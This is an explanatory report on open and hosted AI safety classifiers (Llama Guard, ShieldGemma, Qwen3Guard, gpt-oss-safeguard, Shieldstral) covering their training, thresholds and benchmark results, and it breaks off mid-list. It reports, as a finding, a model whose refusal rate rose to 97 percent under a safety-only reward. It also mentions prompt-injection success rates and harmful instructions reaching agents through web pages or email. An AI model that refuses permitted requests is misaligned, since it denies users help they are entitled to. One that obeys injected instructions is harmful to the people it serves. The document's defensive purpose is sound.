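# Open safety classifiers and moderation APIs: why they can be shared, and what sharing costs

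## What a safety classifier is and where it sits

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that checks whether a piece of content breaks a policy, the written rules for what a product allows. Many developers call it a guard model. The content may be a reader's comment under a news story, a question typed into a chatbot, or the chatbot's answer. When a classifier checks a language model's inputs or outputs, that language model is called the guarded model.

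Several AI companies let outsiders use their safety classifiers. Some release them as open weights, so anyone can download the model's parameters and run them under a stated licence. Others keep the classifier on their own servers and let developers query it over the internet through a hosted API. AI developers have reasons to hold back much of what they make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists the incentive to keep important information proprietary as an obstacle to managing AI risk. Classifiers might be an exception because they need little of what a company builds when it trains a language model.

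### How a language model learns to answer, and to refuse

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. Developers train the network in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, in an enormous body of text. Most of what the model can do with language comes from this stage. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

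A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it is given, whether that is a cake recipe or bomb-making instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and the developer trains the model on those ratings (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *Second Key Update*, 2025). If the raters prefer a polite refusal to working instructions, the model learns to refuse. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. Post-training markedly changes how a model responds. Alibaba's Qwen team needed harmful answers to train a classifier, but its post-trained models rarely produced any, so the team generated them with pretrained models instead (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

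A model's learned refusals are stored in the same weights as its other abilities, and they fail often enough to matter. Bengio and colleagues found that, for models released up to July 2025, attackers given ten attempts at prompt injection (inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards) still succeeded about half the time. Developers therefore combine several protections, a strategy called defence in depth. They train the model to behave safely, put classifiers around it when they deploy it, and monitor how people use it afterwards.

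A safety classifier is a second model with its own weights, which the developer places before or after the guarded model. The developer can replace or remove it without changing the guarded model. It never replies to the user, and its whole output can be a single word or number. Training one can take little compute if a suitable language model already exists. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta turned a language model with 7 billion parameters into a classifier with 500 further training steps on one machine with eight graphics processors.

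### One request, from prompt to reply

An input filter is a classifier that checks the user's prompt. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a bomb. Alibaba Cloud's post *Qwen3Guard* describes a workflow in which the product sends the prompt to the classifier of that name and to the model it guards at the same time. The classifier labels the prompt "Unsafe" and categorizes it as "Violent". The software around the two models, not the classifier, controls whether the conversation continues.

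If the software blocks the request, the application gets an error instead of an answer. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the error has status 400 and the code "content_filter", with a breakdown by type of harm. Production filters can combine learned classifiers with simple rules such as word lists. In one example on Microsoft's community site, the prompt matched a customer's list of banned terms, although the checks for hate and self-harm both rated it "safe".

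If the conversation continues, the guarded model writes a reply, which may well be a refusal because of its post-training. An output filter then checks that reply. Inan and colleagues treat this as a separate task from checking prompts because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it. For example, Qwen3Guard labels the bomb question unsafe, but if the reply declines to help, it labels the reply safe and marks it as a refusal. Other classifiers make this distinction less reliably. OpenAI warns developers that its moderation service can still flag a refusal that discusses the harmful subject.

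Timing also matters, because most chatbots display a reply while the model is still generating it. One version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as it arrives, so the software can stop a reply mid-sentence. OpenAI's moderation scores come only after the full reply has been generated. By then, an application that streams text has already shown the user everything, so OpenAI tells developers to check the results before displaying the output.

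*Announcing Purple Llama* (Meta, 2023) recommends that developers check all inputs and outputs of a language model. For a plain chatbot, that means two checks. An AI agent, which acts through tools such as a search engine or an email account, has more points to check. Microsoft lets customers scan at four: the user's input, the agent's proposed request to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checks, which are still in preview, matter because a web page or an email can contain harmful instructions that the user never typed.

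### What happens to a flagged message

When a classifier flags a message, the developer decides what to do. The strictest option is to block the message, and the mildest is to record the result and let the message through. For models on its platform, Microsoft offers both options and calls them "annotate and block" and "annotate". OpenAI advises against using its scores to block content automatically and suggests logs, audit trails and queues for human review.

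Human review is the oldest of these uses. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the post that launched a comment-scoring tool called Perspective, uses *The New York Times* as its main example. A team there read an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, so the newspaper could open comments on only about 10 percent of articles. Perspective's scores let the moderators sort comments faster, but the moderators still made the decisions.

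A flag can also send the message to a second, more careful classifier. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this for biology and self-harm. A small, fast model picks out anything that touches the subject, and a slower reasoning model named Safety Reasoner then compares that content with a detailed taxonomy, a list of harm categories with a definition for each. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of total computing power. In some circumstances, OpenAI gives the user the reply before Safety Reasoner has finished, and intervenes afterwards if the classifier finds a problem.

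### Thresholds and error rates

A label such as "unsafe" is often based on a numerical score. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" as the first token of its answer, and a developer can use the probability of that token as a score. Shieldstral, a classifier from the French company Mistral, answers a yes-or-no question about the content, and the relative strength of "yes" and "no" becomes a continuous score (*Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026). The developer treats content as a violation if its score is above a threshold, which is 0.5 by default for Shieldstral. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content* (2026) tested Shieldstral on social media posts and counted a post as safe only if its score for every harm label was below 0.5.

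Any threshold misses some violations or flags some harmless messages, and usually does both. For example, if 10 of 100 messages break the policy and a classifier flags 12, at least 2 of the flagged messages are harmless.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 12, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier catches, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 4 of 90, or 4.4 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), here 73 percent. It is low if either figure is low, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

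If the threshold is raised so that the classifier flags only 7 messages, 6 of them violations, precision rises to 86 percent and recall drops to 60 percent. F1 barely changes, falling to 71 percent, but the product changes a good deal for users because the classifier now flags one harmless message instead of four and misses four violations instead of two. Which setting is better depends on the harm in question, which F1 does not take into account.

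Precision also depends on how common violations are. Suppose the recall and false positive rate are the same as in the table, but only 1 message in 1,000 breaks the policy. Out of 100,000 messages, the classifier would catch 80 of the 100 violations and wrongly flag about 4,440 harmless messages, so its precision would be below 2 percent. A product that blocked every flagged message would mostly block harmless ones, which is a strong reason to put a second check behind a sensitive first one.

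The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, and the area under it (AU-PRC) summarises the curve as a number between 0 and 1. A larger area means that the classifier stays precise as the threshold falls and it catches more violations, so people can use AU-PRC to compare classifiers before choosing a threshold. When Google released its ShieldGemma classifiers, *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reported AU-PRC alongside "optimal F1", the F1 at the most favourable threshold. A product team has to pick its threshold without knowing the right answers in advance, so it should expect a somewhat lower F1.

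Qwen3Guard's scores can change a lot depending on where a developer draws the line between safe and unsafe. It has a third label, "controversial", which a developer can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a public test set of real questions to a chatbot, the version with 4 billion parameters scores an F1 of 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another public set, strict mode scores higher, at 90.8 against 76.3, because the people who labelled the two sets had different ideas of what counts as harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives this model an average of 89.3 over seven English prompt benchmarks, but that average uses the better mode on each one. With a single mode used throughout, the model averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older model in the same comparison.

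Thresholds can also become outdated when the model changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns developers that rules relying on its scores may need recalibration. Developers who download a classifier's weights avoid this problem because their copy does not change.

### The main releases

Companies began sharing classifiers before chatbots were common, and the earliest entry here served comment sections.

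- **23 February 2017:** Google and its sister unit Jigsaw launched Perspective, a hosted API, which Roberts (2017) covered that day in *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse*; Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets its closure for the end of 2026.
- **10 August 2022:** OpenAI opened its Moderation endpoint, a free hosted API, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *New and improved content moderation tooling*.
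- **7 December 2023:** Meta released Llama Guard as open weights, with a taxonomy of six harms.
- **31 July 2024:** Google released ShieldGemma as open weights in three sizes, covering four kinds of harm, as Nanda and colleagues announced.
- **23 September 2025:** Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard as open weights, for 119 languages and dialects.
- **29 October 2025:** OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as open weights; it takes a developer's own written policy each time it runs.
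- **4 August 2026:** Mistral released Shieldstral as open weights; it also takes its policy at the time of use, and runs on a single 16-gigabyte graphics processor.

Five competing companies made these seven releases. Part of the explanation must be technical. A classifier is separable if a company can build, use and release it without the guarded model's weights, training data or training system. The technical questions are what makes a classifier separable and when it stops being so. The rest of the explanation is commercial, and the question there is whether any of the five companies lost ground to its rivals by giving its classifiers away.

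## Classifiers trained on a fixed list of harms: Llama Guard and ShieldGemma

Meta built Llama Guard from a language model it had already published, prompts that a competitor had collected, and about 14,000 sets of labels from its own staff. It is a fixed-taxonomy classifier, meaning that Meta trained it to recognise one set list of harms. Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are the same type. The companies described how they built these classifiers in some detail, so readers can see which parts came from the companies' main models and which did not.

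### How Llama Guard turns a message into a score

The base model is Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Meta picked the smallest of the three available sizes because other developers could run it more cheaply. Inan and colleagues trained it to follow a written task, and each task has four parts:

- **The instruction** tells the classifier whether to judge the user's messages or the assistant's. One model can do both jobs because only this wording changes.
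- **The taxonomy** originally had six numbered categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.
- **The conversation** contains the text to judge, which may run over several turns.
- **The output format** asks for "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If the answer is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the violated categories, such as O3.

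Some category definitions are stricter than their titles suggest. When a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, even a supportive reply breaks the policy unless it links to health resources. Criminal planning covers only crimes that fit none of the other five categories.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to disable a jewellery shop's alarm before a burglary. The software around the chatbot puts the question in the conversation part of Llama Guard's prompt, sets the instruction to judge the user, and sends the prompt to the classifier. Like any language model, Llama Guard calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If it gives "unsafe" 0.93 and "safe" 0.07, the score is 0.93, and at a threshold of 0.5 the software treats the question as a violation. Each of the two words is a single token, so the software can get the score from one step of generation. If generation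 continues, Llama Guard should produce the code for criminal planning.

If the chatbot receives the question anyway and refuses, the software can run Llama Guard again. This time the conversation contains both the question and the refusal, and the instruction is to judge the assistant, so the right answer is now "safe".

A developer who wants a score for one harm can delete the other categories from the taxonomy, run the model again, and read the first token. Scoring each of the six harms separately therefore takes six runs.

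### Fourteen thousand labelled exchanges

The prompts used to train and test Llama Guard came from an Anthropic dataset of people's judgements of how harmless replies were. Inan and colleagues kept only the first user message of each conversation. An internal version of Llama then wrote new replies, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's red team, the staff who attack its models to find weaknesses, labelled each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. Three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs went into training and the rest into a test set.

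The team kept this labelling separate from the red teaming of Meta's production models. Publishing the recipe therefore revealed little about how Meta made its main models safe. The recipe used only one unpublished model, the Llama version that wrote the replies, and a published model could probably have written them instead.

The examples are very uneven. Of the 6,769 unsafe prompts, 3,915 concern criminal planning, 166 concern guns and only 89 concern self-harm.

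The team also altered training examples so that the classifier would learn to use the list it was given. In some examples, they removed categories that the message did not violate. In others, they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". The burglary question should therefore come back "safe" if the developer has deleted criminal planning from the list. The team also shuffled the category numbers so the model could not memorise them.

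### What the 2023 tests found

Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. The figures are AU-PRC scores.

| | Meta's test prompts | Meta's test responses | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's service | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

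Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's own test set is weak evidence that it is better in general. The test labels follow the policy Llama Guard was trained on, while its competitors were trained on other policies. For example, OpenAI's service scored 0.035 on prompts about guns, but its taxonomy had no category for weapons.

OpenAI's classifier came out slightly ahead on OpenAI's own set of 1,680 examples, where it had an advantage. ToxicChat is the fairest of these tests because none of the three classifiers was trained on it. Llama Guard led on ToxicChat by about four points, though all three did poorly.

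The older services do worse when compared at a fixed threshold of 0.5. On Meta's test prompts, OpenAI's service had a precision of 87 percent but a recall of only 25 percent. GPT-4, which Inan and colleagues prompted to do the same task without special training, reached an F1 of 82 percent, against 87 percent for Llama Guard. So a small, downloadable classifier did slightly better than the leading general model of the time, at least on the policy it was trained on.

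### Moving Llama Guard to another policy

The taxonomy is ordinary text in the prompt, so a developer can edit it. Inan and colleagues tested such edits on OpenAI's moderation set. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's own categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and two to four examples for each category raised the score to 0.872, which is better than OpenAI's own service. Most of the gain came from the examples, which someone has to choose and label.

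The second experiment changed the weights by training both Llama Guard and the plain Llama 2 model further on portions of the ToxicChat data. Llama Guard needed only 20 percent of the data to match what Llama 2 achieved with all of it. Before this training, the plain model could not do the task at all because its answers did not follow the required format. A released classifier can therefore save a company with its own policy a good deal of labelling, even if the classifier's original taxonomy is of no use.

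### From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4

Meta has since rebuilt the classifier on newer base models. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters and comes from the Llama 3 family, according to OpenRouter's *LlamaGuard 2 8B*. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model is based on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, and Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* gives its taxonomy as 13 hazards defined by MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes shrinking that model further by pruning, which removes parts of the network, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) extends the line to conversations about images.

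Meta released Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. The model card, reproduced in DeepInfra's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, explains how Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model. In each of Scout's expert layers, one subnetwork processes every token, and a router also sends each token to some of sixteen others. Meta deleted the sixteen and the routers, leaving a model of 12 billion parameters that fits on a single graphics processor and keeps much of what Scout learned in pretraining. Meta then trained it on the data from Llama Guard 3 plus new multi-image and multilingual examples.

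Llama Guard 4 is a piece of Scout, one of the models it is meant to guard. Meta revealed little by publishing it, because Meta had already released Scout's weights. A company that keeps its main model secret would have more to consider before publishing a piece of it.

On Meta's own English test of model responses, Llama Guard 4 catches 69 percent of violations and wrongly flags 11 percent of harmless responses. Its F1 is 61 percent, 8 points above Llama Guard 3's. In the other seven languages it catches only 43 percent of violations. Meta also warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections content can require up-to-date facts that a classifier lacks.

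The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is less favorable to Llama Guard 4, which averages an F1 of 75.9 over seven English prompt benchmarks, compared with 79.4 for Llama Guard 3. It also scores about 3 points lower on responses. Meta declined to publish comparisons with competitors' classifiers because they follow different policies, and that objection applies to Qwen's benchmarks as well. But policy differences do not easily explain why Llama Guard 4 does worse than Llama Guard 3, since the two share nearly the same taxonomy.

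Meta still offers Llama Guard in 2026 but appears to have stopped developing it. In March, *Model Cards & Prompt formats* described Llama Guard 4 as Meta's latest safeguard model, designed for the Llama 4 line. *Llama Protections*, the main page for these tools, was online in May. There is no sign of a Llama Guard 5 or a notice ending support.

Meta has moved its model development to another family, which it introduced in April in *Introducing Muse Spark*. Its newest open-weight model, described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), belongs to the same family. Llama Guard users can keep running their copies but may not get updates that cover new harms or languages. Some tools never adopted the last version, Llama Guard 4. Mozilla.ai's documentation for its Llama Guard software covers version 3 and deliberately leaves out version 4, which is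 harder to support because it also processes images.

### ShieldGemma: invented conversations, selected for difficulty

Google instead had a language model, by default its own Gemini, write most of the training examples for ShieldGemma, because real conversations contain few violations and raise privacy problems. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in enough detail for others to repeat it.

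The ShieldGemma team had Gemini list topics that could lead to hate speech, harassment, sexual content or dangerous content, along with kinds of writing such as emails and tweets. A model then wrote prompts from combinations of these. For example, it combined the topic "chef" with stereotypes, a report and the United Kingdom to write a request for a report on how bossy and hot-headed head chefs are. This produced 50,000 prompts and 50,000 pairs of prompt and response. In a second round, one model criticised batches of examples and another wrote more varied or more difficult ones, which added 20,000 examples. Another 14,000 came from Anthropic data.

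Paying people to label all 134,000 would have been expensive, and many of the examples were easy or nearly identical. The team therefore chose 15,000 as follows:

1. A model converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and an algorithm grouped the texts into clusters.
2. Gemma 1, an earlier Google model, estimated the probability that each text broke a policy.
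3. The team preferred texts for which this probability was close to 0.5. A text at 0.52 is informative because the model is nearly guessing, while a text at 0.98 probably teaches it little.
4. It kept some confident cases as well, about 10 percent, in case the model was confidently wrong.
5. It drew from the clusters in turn, so that no one kind of message dominated.

Three people labelled each selected text, and the majority label was used. Human labelling was important because Gemini did not always succeed in writing a harmful prompt, and the labels reflect what the raters saw in the text. The team used 10,500 examples for training, the same volume as Llama Guard, and 4,500 for testing. It also copied some training examples, swapped one identity term for another, such as a different ethnicity, and kept the same label, to stop the classifier from treating the mention of a group as a sign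 of harm.

Google trained three sizes of Gemma 2 on this data, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each request contains one policy and ends with a question that the model must answer with "Yes" or "No". The score compares the probabilities of those two tokens:

score = (Y + α) / (Y + N + 2α)

Y is the probability of "Yes" raised to the power 1/T, and N is the same for "No". Raising either T, the temperature, or α moves the score towards 0.5. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words. With T = 1 and α = 0, the settings Google used for its published results, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Raising α to 0.1 lowers it to 0.70, and raising T to 2 instead lowers it to 0.63. For an overall verdict, the software runs the classifier once per harm and takes the highest score.

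On the OpenAI set, the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma had an AU-PRC of 0.907, against 0.847 for the first Llama Guard. On ToxicChat, it had 0.782 against 0.626. Its average lead was 10.8 points, with a base model of roughly the same size and the same amount of training data. Some of that lead may come from its newer base model. Size made little difference, as the 27-billion version was on average less than 2 points better than the 2-billion version across the two sets.

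On ToxicChat, an open classifier called WildGuard had an F1 of 0.708, ahead of the two smaller ShieldGemma models at 0.704 and 0.694. These figures come from Zeng and colleagues, who nevertheless state that every ShieldGemma model outperformed every competitor. The two ShieldGemma scores also use the best possible threshold, an advantage WildGuard did not have because it gives only a yes-or-no verdict.

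ShieldGemma did worse in later tests. In the Qwen team's comparison, the 9-billion version averages an F1 of 70.4 on English prompts, behind Llama Guard 3. One probable reason is that ShieldGemma looks for only a few kinds of harm, while some benchmarks contain many more.

A classifier of this kind is still a language model, and anyone who downloads it can try to chat with it. Google advises people to use ShieldGemma only for its scores, because it has had no further safety training for conversation. Meta gives a similar warning about Llama Guard. Before the release, it hired outside testers to look for ways to misuse the model, and they found no risks beyond those of Llama 2, which was already public.

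*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) applies the approach to images, using a 4-billion-parameter model that checks for sexual content, violence and gore, and dangerous content. Google generated about 10,000 images for each policy and added 120,000 from the web. For borderline cases, it wrote image prompts on which the first ShieldGemma and a much larger Gemini-based rater disagreed. Gemini also supplied the training labels, replacing most human annotation. On Google's own test of about 500 images per policy, ShieldGemma 2 had F1 scores of 88.6 for sexual content, 93.7 for danger and 85.0 for violence, compared with 80.3, 91.0 and 57.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini using the same policies. GPT-4o mini scored low on violence because it caught every violent image but also flagged many harmless ones. Google made the test images with its own generation pipeline, so the comparison probably favours its model.

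### Qwen3Guard: a middle label and a verdict on every token

Qwen3Guard also has a fixed list of nine harms, including politically sensitive topics and attempts to override a model's instructions. The Qwen team trained it on 1.19 million examples, far more than Meta or Google used. Where people had not supplied labels, several Qwen models voted on them, and their votes agreed closely with a small set of human labels (an F1 above 0.9). To repeat this, a developer needs a strong general model more than a large team of raters.

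The first addition is the "controversial" label. Few existing examples had this label, so the team had to create the labels itself. It had noticed that a classifier becomes more permissive when its training data contains more safe examples. It therefore split the data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair then labeled the half it had not been trained on. Where the pair's labels differed, the team marked the example as controversial.

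The team compared this three-label classifier with an otherwise similar two-label one. In the better of its two modes, the three-label classifier scored about 10 points higher in F1 on ToxicChat and 5 points higher on Aegis. In the worse mode, it scored lower than the two-label classifier on both datasets.

The second addition is a token-by-token version called Stream. The ordinary Qwen3Guard writes its verdict as text after reading the whole reply. To use it on a reply in progress, the software has to resend everything each time more text arrives. If it does so every 32 tokens, a 200-token reply takes seven readings, which add up to 872 tokens. Stream reads each token once. After each token, a small extra layer converts the classifier's internal state into probabilities for safe, controversial and unsafe. Stream needs only the guarded model's text, because the internal state it uses is the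 classifier's own.

Training Stream required labels that show where in a reply the harm begins. To find that point, the team cut each harmful reply off after every token and had several language models complete it in different ways. The ordinary Qwen3Guard then classified the completions, and the token became a candidate if at least 85 percent of them were unsafe or controversial. This test alone can flag a harmless opening that models tend to continue badly, so a larger Qwen model also judged the cut-off text by itself. The team marked the start of the harm at the first token flagged by both tests.

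In use, the software acts only when two tokens in a row look harmful, so a single odd token can't stop a reply. Accuracy is about 2 points of F1 lower on average. On 813 replies in which people had marked the first harmful sentence, Stream first flagged harm in that sentence about 86 percent of the time. It was slower on text that included a model's reasoning before its answer, catching the harm within the first 128 tokens in about two thirds of cases.

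Others have since used the released weights. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which introduces a rival streaming classifier called StreamGuard, uses the ordinary Qwen3Guard to score possible continuations of a reply.

The Qwen team also used Qwen3Guard to train a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning. When the team rewarded every answer that Qwen3Guard judged safe, the model's refusal rate rose from 13 to 97 percent. Adding a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusals brought the refusal rate down to 5 percent. The share of answers that WildGuard judged safe still rose from 65 to 98 percent. Anyone who downloads the classifier can do the same with their own model, so its release gives competitors some help with post-training as well as with filtering.

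### Why a new policy usually means new training

A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms learns much of its policy from its training labels. When Meta's red team labelled a kind reply to a suicidal user as unsafe, and the reply had no link to help, Llama Guard learned from that judgement. A counselling service that disagreed could delete the corresponding rule from the prompt, but the classifier would still have learned from the old labels.

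Removing a whole category from Llama Guard should be easier than adding or redefining one, because training included examples with missing categories. The one-point gain from substituting OpenAI's categories suggests that a new description by itself changes little. ShieldGemma 2 also accepts user-written policies, but Google tuned it only for its three original harms and lists this as a limitation. Qwen3Guard lets developers choose between two settings, both of which come from the Qwen team's data.

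A company whose rules differ substantially from the built-in ones has to collect labels and retrain the classifier, and do so again when its rules change. OpenAI and Mistral designed gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral to avoid this by taking the policy as input with each request.

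## Classifiers that read a written policy: gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral are both classifiers that take the policy as text with each request. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, while Shieldstral answers one yes-or-no question with one token.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss, its earlier pair of open-weight language models. It comes in two sizes, both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy them. The larger has 117 billion parameters, but only 5.1 billion are active for any one token, and the model fits on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The smaller has 21 billion parameters, with 3.6 billion active. Both models read only text.

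The developer supplies a policy and the content to judge against it, which can be a user's message, a model's reply or a whole conversation. The model writes a chain of thought, working through the policy, and then states its conclusion. The developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, depending on how much delay is acceptable in the product.

The policy can cover topics other than safety. OpenAI gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a tutorial for developers, recommends a policy with four parts: definitions of the key terms, a list of what to flag, a list of what not to flag, and four to six short labelled examples.

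The forum's policy might define a cheat as software that changes how the game runs, flag posts that share or sell one, and allow complaints about cheaters. Suppose a member writes that he lost three matches to someone who could see through walls. A word filter could easily flag this post because it describes a cheat. gpt-oss-safeguard should recognize the post as a complaint, which the policy allows, and label it safe. If the moderators later decide to forbid accusations against named players, they add a line to the policy, and it applies from the next post onwards.

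The tutorial warns against words like "generally" and "usually", which leave the exceptions undefined. It suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens, based on early testing, although the model can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Longer policies also cost more to run, because the software sends the policy with every item.

A developer can find badly worded rules by reading the chain of thought to see which rule the model applied. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the chain of thought can contain invented content, including language that does not match the developer's policy. OpenAI did not directly optimize this text during training. In the model card, OpenAI says the text is meant for developers and safety staff, not general users, so a platform should not paste it into a notice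 explaining why it removed a post.

### Training on expert judgements

gpt-oss-safeguard is the open version of Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that gives OpenAI's products a slower second check. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement fine-tuning. The model receives a policy and a piece of content, writes its reasoning, and picks a label. If the label matches the correct judgement of human experts, the model earns a reward, and the training algorithm makes the kind of reasoning that led there more likely. Over many examples, the model learns to get from the wording of a policy to the label an expert would choose.

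This differs from how Meta trained Llama Guard. Both methods need human labels, but OpenAI uses them mainly to teach the model how to apply a policy, which can itself change. OpenAI can therefore update a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI has described the method only in outline, and its technical report omits the size and content of the training set. Outsiders can download the model but could not repeat its training from the report, whereas they nearly could with ShieldGemma.

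OpenAI advises against using the fine-tuned models as chatbots, but it tested them in that role. On its standard tests of harmful requests, they generally scored within 1 to 3 points of the original gpt-oss models. OpenAI added no biology or cybersecurity data in training, so it judged that its earlier worst-case estimates for gpt-oss still applied.

### What OpenAI measured

In OpenAI's main test, the model receives several policies at once and must label each item under every policy. An item counts as correct only if all its labels are right. The table shows this multi-policy accuracy, along with F1 scores on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat, which were also used to test the older classifiers.

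| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scoring is harsh, so a model can score 46 percent overall while being right more often on each policy. If each item came with ten policies and the model's errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6 percent of the time on each policy would get all ten right only 46 percent of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies per item, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on a single policy from these figures.

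Fine-tuning added 14 points to the larger model's multi-policy accuracy and 11 or 12 to the smaller one's. On the two public datasets, where each model used one prompt or set of policies, fine-tuning added only 2 to 4 points of F1. The original gpt-oss models could already apply a simple policy fairly well, so the training probably helped most with distinguishing between several policies.

OpenAI found it especially surprising that such small models beat gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general reasoning model. The 120b model leads by 3.1 points, but the 20b model leads by only 0.4, which is too small to mean much. The test is also internal and uses OpenAI's labels as the correct answers, and the fine-tuned models had presumably learned from similar labels. On ToxicChat, which outsiders built, gpt-5-thinking scored slightly higher than both released models. The better argument for the released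 models is that they perform nearly as well as gpt-5-thinking and are small enough for a developer to run.

The 120b model has more than five times as many parameters as the 20b, but the two tied on one public test set and the 20b was slightly ahead on the other. Safety Reasoner's lead over the released models is clearer on the multi-policy test, at 6 points or more. OpenAI therefore kept a stronger version for itself, which matters in judging how much it gave up by releasing the other two.

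OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard working directly from the policy. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each used about 10,500 training examples. OpenAI also says that reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to apply the model to everything on a large platform. It recommends this kind of classifier mainly for new or changing harms, for subjects too subtle for a small classifier, for developers with few examples, and for products that can wait for a good label.

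### Why reasoning is slow, and how OpenAI rations it

A language model runs its whole network once for each token it generates. Llama Guard needs one run to produce its score, but if gpt-oss-safeguard writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its label, it needs about 300 runs, one after another, and the user may be waiting for all of them.

OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner reads. They are similar to the ones behind its public moderation service, and OpenAI sets them up for high recall. As a made-up example, suppose 100 of 100,000 messages break the policy. The fast classifier catches 95 of them but also flags 4,000 harmless messages, so on its own it would have a precision of about 2 percent. Safety Reasoner then reads only the 4,095 flagged messages. If it confirms 86 of the 95 violations and wrongly flags 40 of the harmless messages, precision rises to 68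 percent.

The 5 violations that the fast classifier missed never reach the second model, so it can't catch them however well it reasons. A false alarm at the first stage only wastes some computing, because the second stage can clear it. It therefore makes sense to set the first threshold low.

Safety Reasoner also checks images and videos from the Sora 2 model in steps as they are generated, and can block them partway. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and uses a lot of compute to apply them carefully, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the real risks are. OpenAI reports that this safety reasoning has used up to 16 percent of total compute in some launches. A company that only downloads gpt-oss-safeguard gets the reasoning model but has to build the first stage itself or use one of the small classifiers that other companies have released.

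### Shieldstral: one question and one token

Mistral designed Shieldstral for products that need different rules, since content that is fine in a cybersecurity tool may be harmful on a mental-health platform. Mistral also wanted a classifier small enough to run on every message. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters, built on Mistral's Ministral 3B, that reads text, images or both.

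Each request contains a fixed system message, which tells the model to answer only "yes" or "no", and three fields that the developer fills in:

- **The instruction** sets the context and how strict to be, for example that the model is a strict moderator with a low tolerance for borderline content.
- **The query** is one yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence.
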